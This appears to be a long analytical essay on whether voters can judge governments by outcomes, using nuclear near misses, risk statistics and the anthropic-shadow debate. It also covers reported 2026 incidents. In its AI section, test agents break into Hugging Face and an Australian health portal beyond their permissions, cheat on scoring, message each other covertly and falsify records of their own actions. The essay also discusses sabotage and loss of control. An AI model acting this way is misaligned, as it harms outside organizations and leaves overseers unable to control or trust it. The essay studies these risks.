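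Voters have no such claim on a government. They can remove it at the next election, but they can't take back the earlier terms it won because of the boom. Iceland went further than most countries by prosecuting Geir Haarde, who was prime minister when its banks collapsed. In 2012 a special court convicted him of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the approaching crisis, cleared him of the three more serious charges and imposed no punishment. If a catastrophe had destroyed the country's courts and elections, Icelanders could not have prosecuted him or voted a government out.

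## Nuclear near misses and the years without nuclear war

The central bankers at Jackson Hole in 2005 could look back on about 20 calm years. The countries with nuclear weapons can point to a much longer record, because nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Lewis and Pelopidas noted in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) that people commonly regard the decades since as a success, particularly in nuclear-armed countries.

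The years without nuclear war, like any period in which a feared event does not happen, may reflect skill, luck or the absence of any danger. Near misses, which could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance, can help to tell these explanations apart. Several occurred during the Cold War, but voters usually learned how serious they had been only after the people responsible had left office.

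### Three near misses

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. One bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree, while the other ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telling Pentagon officials in a top-secret meeting in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

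Newspapers reported the crash at once, but the Air Force assured the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in 1962 that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed. In a secret 1969 memo, a weapons engineer named Parker Jones corrected this to three out of four. He believed that only one simple switch had prevented an explosion, and that a short circuit could have closed it. A defender of the design might reply that the last switch was there for this situation, and it worked. The Guardian published Jones's memo in September 2013. By then, Americans had voted in 13 presidential elections since the crash.

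On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The destroyers' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew were short of air and out of contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. He calmed down after talking to two other officers, and the submarine surfaced.

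One of those officers was Vasily Arkhipov, who has since become famous. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that his courage "may have singlehandedly stopped a Soviet nuclear attack" during the crisis. Arkhipov plays a smaller part in Orlov's account. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns nearby, which the captain could have mistaken for an attack. Other officers from the same group of submarines have doubted that the captain ever ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov's story became public in 2002, by which time the United States had held ten presidential elections since the crisis.

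The third case is a Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system reported one American missile heading for the Soviet Union, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radar showed nothing, and he reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

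It is uncertain how close this came to war. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors would also have waited for radar confirmation. When he received an award at the United Nations in 2006, the Russian mission said that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. But Soviet leaders at the time seriously feared a surprise attack, and a warning from Petrov would have left them only minutes to decide. His former commander described the incident publicly in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Soviet citizens had never had a chance to vote their rulers out for building an unreliable warning system.

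These three cases involved different kinds of danger. An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a terrible accident, but it would have led to war only if someone had mistaken it for an attack. A nuclear torpedo fired at American ships during the missile crisis would have been much harder to contain. No one can reliably quantify how close any of the three came to disaster.

### What voters did not know

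Americans voted in congressional elections ten days after B-59 surfaced. President Kennedy's approval rating rose by more than ten points that autumn, and his party gained seats in the Senate. Voters knew he had got Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war, but not about B-59's nuclear torpedo or his private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy may well have deserved their approval, but they could not tell how much of the result was due to luck, or even what he had done to get it.

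A voter can't simply look up how many near misses there have been. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, the journalist who obtained Jones's memo, says the American military's list of 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons is inaccurate and omits important events.

Chatham House's *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) cites behavioural research suggesting that the public and politicians take more interest in nuclear policy when governments declassify information. Nuclear-armed governments worry about exposing weaknesses and inviting outside scrutiny, and when they do release information, they often play down how serious an accident was. Chatham House argues that this secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone accountable and harder for the armed forces to learn from their mistakes.

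Some secrecy is reasonable, since a government would be foolish to tell its enemies that its warning satellites mistake clouds for missiles. But this reason no longer applies once the equipment is out of use. In the mid-1960s the Air Force retired the type of bomb that fell on Goldsboro, yet Jones's memo stayed secret for more than 40 years after that.

When people hear about a nuclear accident quickly, officials sometimes lose their jobs. In August 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them across the country. The press reported it within a week, and the Air Force changed its rules for handling and labelling the weapons. The following June, after a second mistake came to light, the defence secretary removed the Air Force's civilian and military chiefs. Voters played no direct part, although the defence secretary worked for a president who had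 to answer to the public.

Denmark came closest to a direct electoral test. On 21 January 1968, two days before a Danish general election, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and scattered radioactive material. Danish policy banned nuclear weapons from the country's territory. The governing Social Democrats lost the election, although an earlier quarrel over wages that had brought down their parliamentary majority probably mattered much more. A Social Democratic prime minister had quietly let the Americans keep nuclear weapons at Thule in a 1957 letter, but voters could not have held this against the party because the public did not learn about the letter until 1995.

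The United States stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash, which nobody could hide. The flights had continued for seven years after the Goldsboro accident. Long-range missiles had also made them less necessary, so the crash was not the only reason they ended.

### What 81 quiet years can rule out

Without reliable information about near misses, voters have only the record of years without nuclear war. Suppose the risk of nuclear war has been the same, *p*, in every year since 1945. The chance of 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. Statisticians call 3.6% the 95% upper bound. The true risk could be higher, but then 81 years without nuclear war would have had less than a 5% chance.

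| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of a war in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 44% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 19% | 7.8% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 2% | 19% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it does not show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. A child born today would have a better than even chance of seeing a nuclear war by age 80 if the yearly risk were 1%, and about an 8% chance if it were 0.1%.

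The best single estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war depends heavily on what someone believed beforehand. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely. After 81 years without nuclear war, it gives a 1 in 83 chance of one in the next year, or about 1.2%. Someone who already thought nuclear deterrence was very reliable would estimate a much lower risk, and the years without nuclear war would not prove them wrong.

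A voter has an even harder problem, because she has to judge one government rather than eight decades. Suppose she thinks her government is equally likely to be running a 1% or a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war. A quiet four-year term is almost as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, so afterwards she should put the probability of the lower risk at only about 51%. If the same policy continued, she would need about 255 quiet years to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the lower risk. The full 81 years without nuclear war would only bring her to about two to one.

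The risk has also varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war during the missile crisis had been between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in every other year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 62%, which is higher than for a steady risk of 1% a year. So the record fits a history in which one government took most of the risk at least as well as one in which every government took a share. A voter who looks only at whether war broke out would rate all of those governments the same.

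Voters could learn much faster from near misses, which happen more often than wars. Suppose one near miss in 20 leads to war. A government that runs a 1% yearly risk of war will have a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and a government that runs a 0.1% risk will have a 2% chance.

- Four years without a near miss would raise an even chance that the government is careful to 69%, compared with 51% for four years without a war.
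- Reaching ten-to-one odds would take less than 12 years instead of 255.
- If there was a near miss in the first year, the odds would be ten to one that the government was the reckless one.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that voters hear about every near miss and that the one-in-20 figure is right for both governments. Experts still disagree about how dangerous the B-59 incident was, even after decades of research, and one government may have better safeguards than another against a false alarm leading to war. Governments would also have an incentive to hide their near misses, since doing so would make them look careful.

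### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

Some catastrophes would leave no one to observe them, which can distort the evidence. This distortion is called an observation selection effect. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that members of a species can only ever find that it has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often the deadliest disasters happen.

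The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already set out the mathematics in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), using the example of a huge volcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. By one speculative account, Toba left only about 1,000 people alive. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

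- Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption and 500 don't.
- People survive on only 50 of the planets that have one.
- That leaves 550 planets with people on them. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past.

In general, if the event has probability *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*, the share of survivors who find it in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). Survivors who took 9% as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the chance of survival were only 1%, the factor would be about 50. If nobody could survive such an event, no observers would ever find one in their past, however common it was elsewhere. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for disasters of that kind.

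The effect would be small for nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive. If there were a 90% chance that someone would survive a war to study the record, a true 50% chance of war would look like 47%.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors have no bias to correct for even when nearly everyone dies. He accepts that survivors will usually find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk suggests. But they also know they have survived, which is evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel out.

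For example, suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They know that each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 9% (one in 11).

- They would be about 281 times as likely to last 11 periods if the risk were 9%.
- Given that they lasted, they would be about 3.9 times as likely to find exactly one eruption if the risk were 50%, because a dangerous planet still has people on it only if it was lucky enough to have few eruptions.
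- Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 9%.

They would get the same odds if eruptions were harmless. Counting past eruptions therefore works, and people who worry about the anthropic shadow are wrong to use the second step without the first. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when she interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

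He also imagines a Martian whose planet has never been in danger. She studies the Earth's history and counts the same eruptions that people on Earth do. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so no selection effect can distort her estimate. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should surely reach the same conclusion. Unlike the Martian, the person on Earth could not have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, but this doesn't change what their shared evidence supports.

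One reply is that survival is not evidence of anything, because nobody can observe that they do not exist. On this view, the first step of the calculation disappears. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay that reached much the same conclusion as Thomas, answers with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again, with either gun. If his survival were not evidence about which gun he has, he would have no reason to keep it. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for players who switch. A critic who had defended the reply in the essay's comments later withdrew his argument.

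A better reply is that if the universe contains enough inhabited planets, some will survive however high the risk is, so the fact that somebody survived is not evidence about the risk. The essay grants that the shadow then returns if survivors compare themselves only with people at the same stage of their own planet's history, but objects that this choice of comparison is arbitrary and that other choices give different answers. Thomas avoids the problem by insisting that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, whatever effect those chances have on how many people exist. He admits that other philosophers will dispute this.

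Thomas's argument seems stronger, mainly because it is hard to say why the Martian and the Earthling should disagree. If the risk is high, nearly all the survivors will underestimate it, but there will be few survivors.

The dispute makes almost no difference to a voter. A government might be running either a 1% or a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If Thomas is right, four years without catastrophe raise the probability that the risk is the lower one from 50% to 51%, while if survival is no evidence, it stays at 50%. After 81 years the figures are 68% and 50%, but no voter can wait that long to judge a government.

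The dispute over selection effects matters much more to scientists who study long records. Human beings have existed for about 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that survival for that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. They worried that a selection effect might undermine this result, but Thomas argues that it does not. New technologies have no record of comparable length.

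### When a near miss makes people careless

Voters who do hear about a near miss may still draw the wrong lesson. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to success in one version and failure in another, and in a third only chance prevented failure. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. This extends the finding about outcome bias in surgery, since people credited the manager for a good outcome even when the story showed it was lucky.

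In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants ran a Mars rover day by day and decided whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone received data about past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose a driver doesn't know whether the chance of wheel damage on each trip is 20% or 60%, and thinks both equally likely. After three trips without damage, she should lower her estimate for the next trip from 40% to about 24%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that participants became less afraid of failure without necessarily lowering their estimate of its probability.

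Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. They studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, with participants ranging from novices to people with experience of such hazards. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

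A family whose house comes through a hurricane undamaged may remember that the storm did them no harm, or that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a few feet. Both are true, so a government that controls how the public hears about a near miss can influence whether people become complacent or cautious. After Goldsboro, for example, the Air Force could truthfully say that there had been no nuclear explosion.

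Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks that officials then warned them about. By contrast, in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, 106 Irish agricultural students reported a near miss on a farm in the past year, and between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the hazard, rated the risk as high. The near misses may have made them more wary, but these students may also have worked on more dangerous farms, which would cause both more near misses and more worry.

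The farm students also had an advantage over voters, because someone who has just jumped out of the way of a bull knows it was a near miss, while few people ever experience a nuclear near miss directly. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses that organizations could have learned from but often did not. She blamed poor leadership in some cases and ordinary psychology in others.

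The Cuban missile crisis was unusual because everyone could see that a disaster had almost happened, even though they did not know about B-59. The leaders involved soon took precautions. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link so that they would not have to negotiate through slow telegrams and radio broadcasts again. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The public knew nothing about the false alarm of 1983, so it could not have the same effect on them. Petrov's superiors knew about it and reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date.

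## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

Jones's memo about the bombs at Goldsboro became public 52 years after the crash. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, the news took between five days and several months to come out. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading AI developers, were all testing such agents when some of the agents got into other organizations' systems. The companies had not intended this, and the known harm was small. But how people found out about each break-in helps show which AI disasters voters could judge in time.

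### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI tools that scan its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct most of what the intruder had done, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

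OpenAI also did not know at first that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, staff investigating an alarm about agents in OpenAI's own network found login credentials for Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

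According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity that set off the alarm was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have traced the agents eventually, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents brought down an internal system, OpenAI took the system offline and blocked the weakness they had used. The people leading that response did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it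 mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent entered its statistics portal early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but the portal held no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces who knew what and when, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

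- OpenAI found the break-in around 11 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. By then 53 days had passed.
- It took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42am on 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public.
- Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.
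- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, 14 days after the email and 97 days after the break-in.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and other sources give the gap between the break-in and the email as 84 days, using the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. In Australian time, the gap was 83 days.

OpenAI said it had spent the month before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during that month, but the government did not receive formal notice until a week after the meeting. Albanese criticized the delay, with good reason. But his own government's systems had also failed to detect the intruder, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI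 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported him saying that the investigation would cover that failure too. The emails showing how slowly the news spread within the government were released on 23 November because a senator had asked for them.

The review that uncovered the Australian Medicare break-in seems to have grown out of the Hugging Face investigation. On 28 July OpenAI had reported that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large. That probably remained true, since the Medicare break-in did much less damage, but readers would not have guessed from the report that an agent had been inside a government website. If Hugging Face had failed to detect the intrusion into its own systems, the Medicare break-in might well have stayed hidden too.

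### An empty record in early July

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the public learned that Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* says people regard the Google case as the first known of its kind, but Anthropic's dates suggest that its own cases began earlier.

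| Whose systems | First break-in | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's part on 21 July) | 5 days (10 days) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three months or more |
| Three companies (Google) | May | By September | September | Three months or more |

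A voter who looked for AI break-ins on 10 July would have found none of these four cases, although agents from all three companies had already been inside other people's systems. Only one case became public quickly, and it is the only one in which the victim is known to have caught the intruder.

### Why people could judge these cases

Hugging Face had security staff who were watching, its own log, and no reason to protect OpenAI. It could also undo most of the damage. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no tampering with the models that the public uses. Within seven weeks of the break-in, the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators had all published accounts.

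The Medicare case had no alert victim, so everything depended on OpenAI keeping logs, searching them and choosing to speak. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* noted in November that developers could still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. (Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them.)

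Even good logs have limits. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators read roughly 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and thought. Most were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the software that would score the test rather than any human reader, but the investigators could not rule out more skilful ones.

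OpenAI chose the dates the team would examine and could remove confidential material from the report, although the investigators said they had pointed out any important cuts. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that they had made some drafting decisions partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This admission makes the report more believable, and also shows how much an outside inquiry depends on the goodwill of the company it investigates.

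The agreed questions left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a proper inquiry should ask this and should check whether the developer's remedies would work. The first question matters most for judging how close the attack came to a disaster. Luck seems to have helped. A large share of the agents stopped all at once early on 12 July, while the attack was under way, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

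Voters also cannot vote OpenAI out, so they can judge only what their government did before and after the break-in. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting of incidents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, that the police had not opened an investigation, and that OpenAI was unlikely to face any consequences. Albanese, who had called the situation "obviously unacceptable" in September, now described the hack as minor. Both descriptions are fair, but people who hear the second are likely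 to take fewer precautions, as the near-miss experiments found. American voters could respond in that month's midterm elections.

### A sudden loss of control

The worst AI disasters researchers fear would lack some or all of the features that made it possible to judge the 2026 cases. In a sudden loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, and people can no longer stop or correct them. The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how fast this could happen. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to wide control of several groups of machines. Then, from 13 to 19 July, agents worked their way through OpenAI's own network before the alarm went off. Both periods were far shorter than the few years between elections.

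If such a disaster ended elections, the threat of losing the next election could not give a ruler any more reason to prevent it. The table shows this by comparing how much a precaution is worth, as a share of the value of office, to an elected ruler and to one who never faces voters. It again assumes that the precaution cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and that voters re-elect two-thirds of incumbents after a quiet four-year term and none after a catastrophe.

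| | Ruler who never faces voters | Elected ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The country and its elections survive | 0% | 2.4% |
| The catastrophe destroys government and elections | 3.5% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the unelected ruler stays in office after the catastrophe, so concern for his job gives him no reason to act. The elected ruler's 2.4% comes entirely from the voters. In the second row, both rulers lose office in the catastrophe whatever anyone thinks of them. Elections slightly weaken the incentive to act, because the elected ruler has a one-in-three chance of being out of office anyway and so has less to lose.

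Neither figure includes a ruler's wish to stay alive, which surely matters more than his wish to be re-elected. But a dictator wants to stay alive just as much. If the catastrophe is that the incumbent himself seizes power using AI systems that obey him, he keeps office because of it, so wanting to keep his job gives him a reason to cause it.

### Undetected sabotage

An AI system that writes software or does research could deliberately leave a weakness in its work, or do the work badly while appearing to try. If no one noticed, no victim would raise the alarm and no one would have a reason to search the logs. The harm might come years later, when a different party was in office, and investigators might attribute it to an ordinary fault.

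The Medicare break-in was a mild version of this, since nobody knew about it for 53 days. Inspection is the usual remedy for hidden harm, and it worked once OpenAI looked. It would work less well against a system that could change the records inspectors rely on. The agents in July were experimenting with changing such records, even if only to get a better score.

Rulers who care only about the next election also have little reason to order such inspections. Their government will look bad to voters if a search finds sabotage, but it can expect a clean record without a search for as long as the sabotage stays hidden. Nuclear-armed governments had the same reason to keep quiet about their accidents, but they at least knew about them.

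### A gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers worry more about a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without any single event and without any AI system breaking a rule or escaping control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. That need would fade if AI systems took over these roles. A state funded mostly by AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Losing influence in one area would also make people more likely to lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to change the law.

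Suppose people lost 2% of their remaining influence over government every year. They would lose about 8% in a four-year term and half in 34 years, over eight or nine governments. None would stand out as the one to punish. If AI was making the country richer at the same time, people who vote based on the economy would reward each government, and perhaps most of all the ones that moved fastest.

One objection is that this process would probably begin with job losses, which voters notice and resent as much as anything that happens under a government, so they might demand a change of course while their votes still counted. This seems right if people's incomes fall along with their influence. But a government could keep incomes up with generous payments, and then voters who asked Fiorina's question, whether their own lives had got better or worse, might honestly answer that they had got better.

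Voting would also become less effective along the way. Retrospective voting works only if losing an election takes power away from the loser. If the important decisions had moved to AI systems or to the companies that ran them, voters could keep replacing governments without changing much else.

### Do small failures give enough warning?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to perform well in less important settings before anyone trusted it with great power, so a tendency to misbehave should show up while the stakes were low. On this view, small harms come first and are far more common than large ones, and people learn from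 them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, meaning the ability to notice failures early, limit the damage and recover.

Harms that vary in severity usually give plenty of warning. If one break-in in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through the first 100 break-ins without a catastrophe (0.999¹⁰⁰). That would leave time to learn, provided the rate doesn't rise as the systems improve.

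Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it would rise abruptly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future into the time before AI systems are capable of killing everyone and the time after. Engineers can run as many tests as they like in the first period, but in the second their methods have to work the first time, on systems that differ in important ways from the ones they tested. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that small failures will come first, but they reject the idea that correcting the faults of weak systems is useful practice for controlling much stronger ones.

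Both sides expected incidents of roughly this kind, so the break-ins alone favour neither, but the details are more informative. Hugging Face noticed the attack, removed the agents, and used AI tools to analyse in hours a log that would usually take days, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The agents also conspired poorly. They got in each other's way, and many kept attacking when they already had the answers they needed, because they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they had got them. OpenAI pointed out that the attacks did not improve their scores.

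Other details fit the pessimists better. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people decide how much power a system gets, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but went ahead anyway. The repairs in early July fixed the weakness the agents had used but didn't change their tendency to look for one, so the agents soon found another.

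The pessimists' case is also harder to test. Any incident that people live to study comes before the feared catastrophe, so Yudkowsky and Soares can always say that it involved systems too weak to count. They could still be right, but their argument has to rest on how AI systems are built and trained, because no number of survivable incidents could refute it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, took a position between the two. She called the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Such a warning would be useful only if people acted on it now. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, so a good record in tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

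OpenAI's response to each failure may be the best evidence on whether people learn from small ones. When staff traced an alarm to a hacking test in June, they let the test continue. When agents brought down an internal system in July, OpenAI closed one weakness and resumed testing two days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped the test, locked away the model responsible and delayed the training of new ones. In late September, days after the Medicare case became public, it also postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Until the attack, OpenAI's response had grown with the damage already done, much as a voter's does. This works well enough if each failure is only somewhat worse than the last. The next failure after the outage, also in July,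 was a break-in at another company, and OpenAI could still apologize and make repairs.

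## The American midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. President Trump's Republicans lost control of both. They would very probably have lost whatever their position on AI, and the clearest votes on AI concerned data centres, the huge buildings that house its computers. Many commentators concluded that voters had punished the Republicans for siding with the AI industry, which Trump preferred to leave to police itself. If they were right, the result would help the results-based defence, since voters would have noticed a series of small failures and removed the party in charge before a large one.

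### The results that bear on AI

Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and people nearby complain of noise. Sunnucks reports in *Blue blowout* that measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in 41 places and passed in all but one, a town in North Dakota. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected rezoning land for a data centre.

Some measures banned data centres outright, while others only changed zoning rules or required an extra approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes most regulation, pointed out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Campaigners could also choose where to force a vote, and would not usually pick a town where they expected to lose.

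Two state legislators who had written AI laws won seats in the House, but neither win is strong evidence of what voters think of such laws. Scott Wiener ran in San Francisco, one of the safest Democratic areas in the country. Manny Rutinel ran in a Colorado district that a Republican had won by less than one percentage point in 2024, so an ordinary swing to the Democrats would have been enough for him to win.

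Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, had already lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. His loss did not clearly show that voters opposed regulation either, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### Why success rates mislead

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, tried to influence AI policy. Public First, with backing from Anthropic, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Leading the Future wants lighter ones, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit (2026) gives these figures:

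| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

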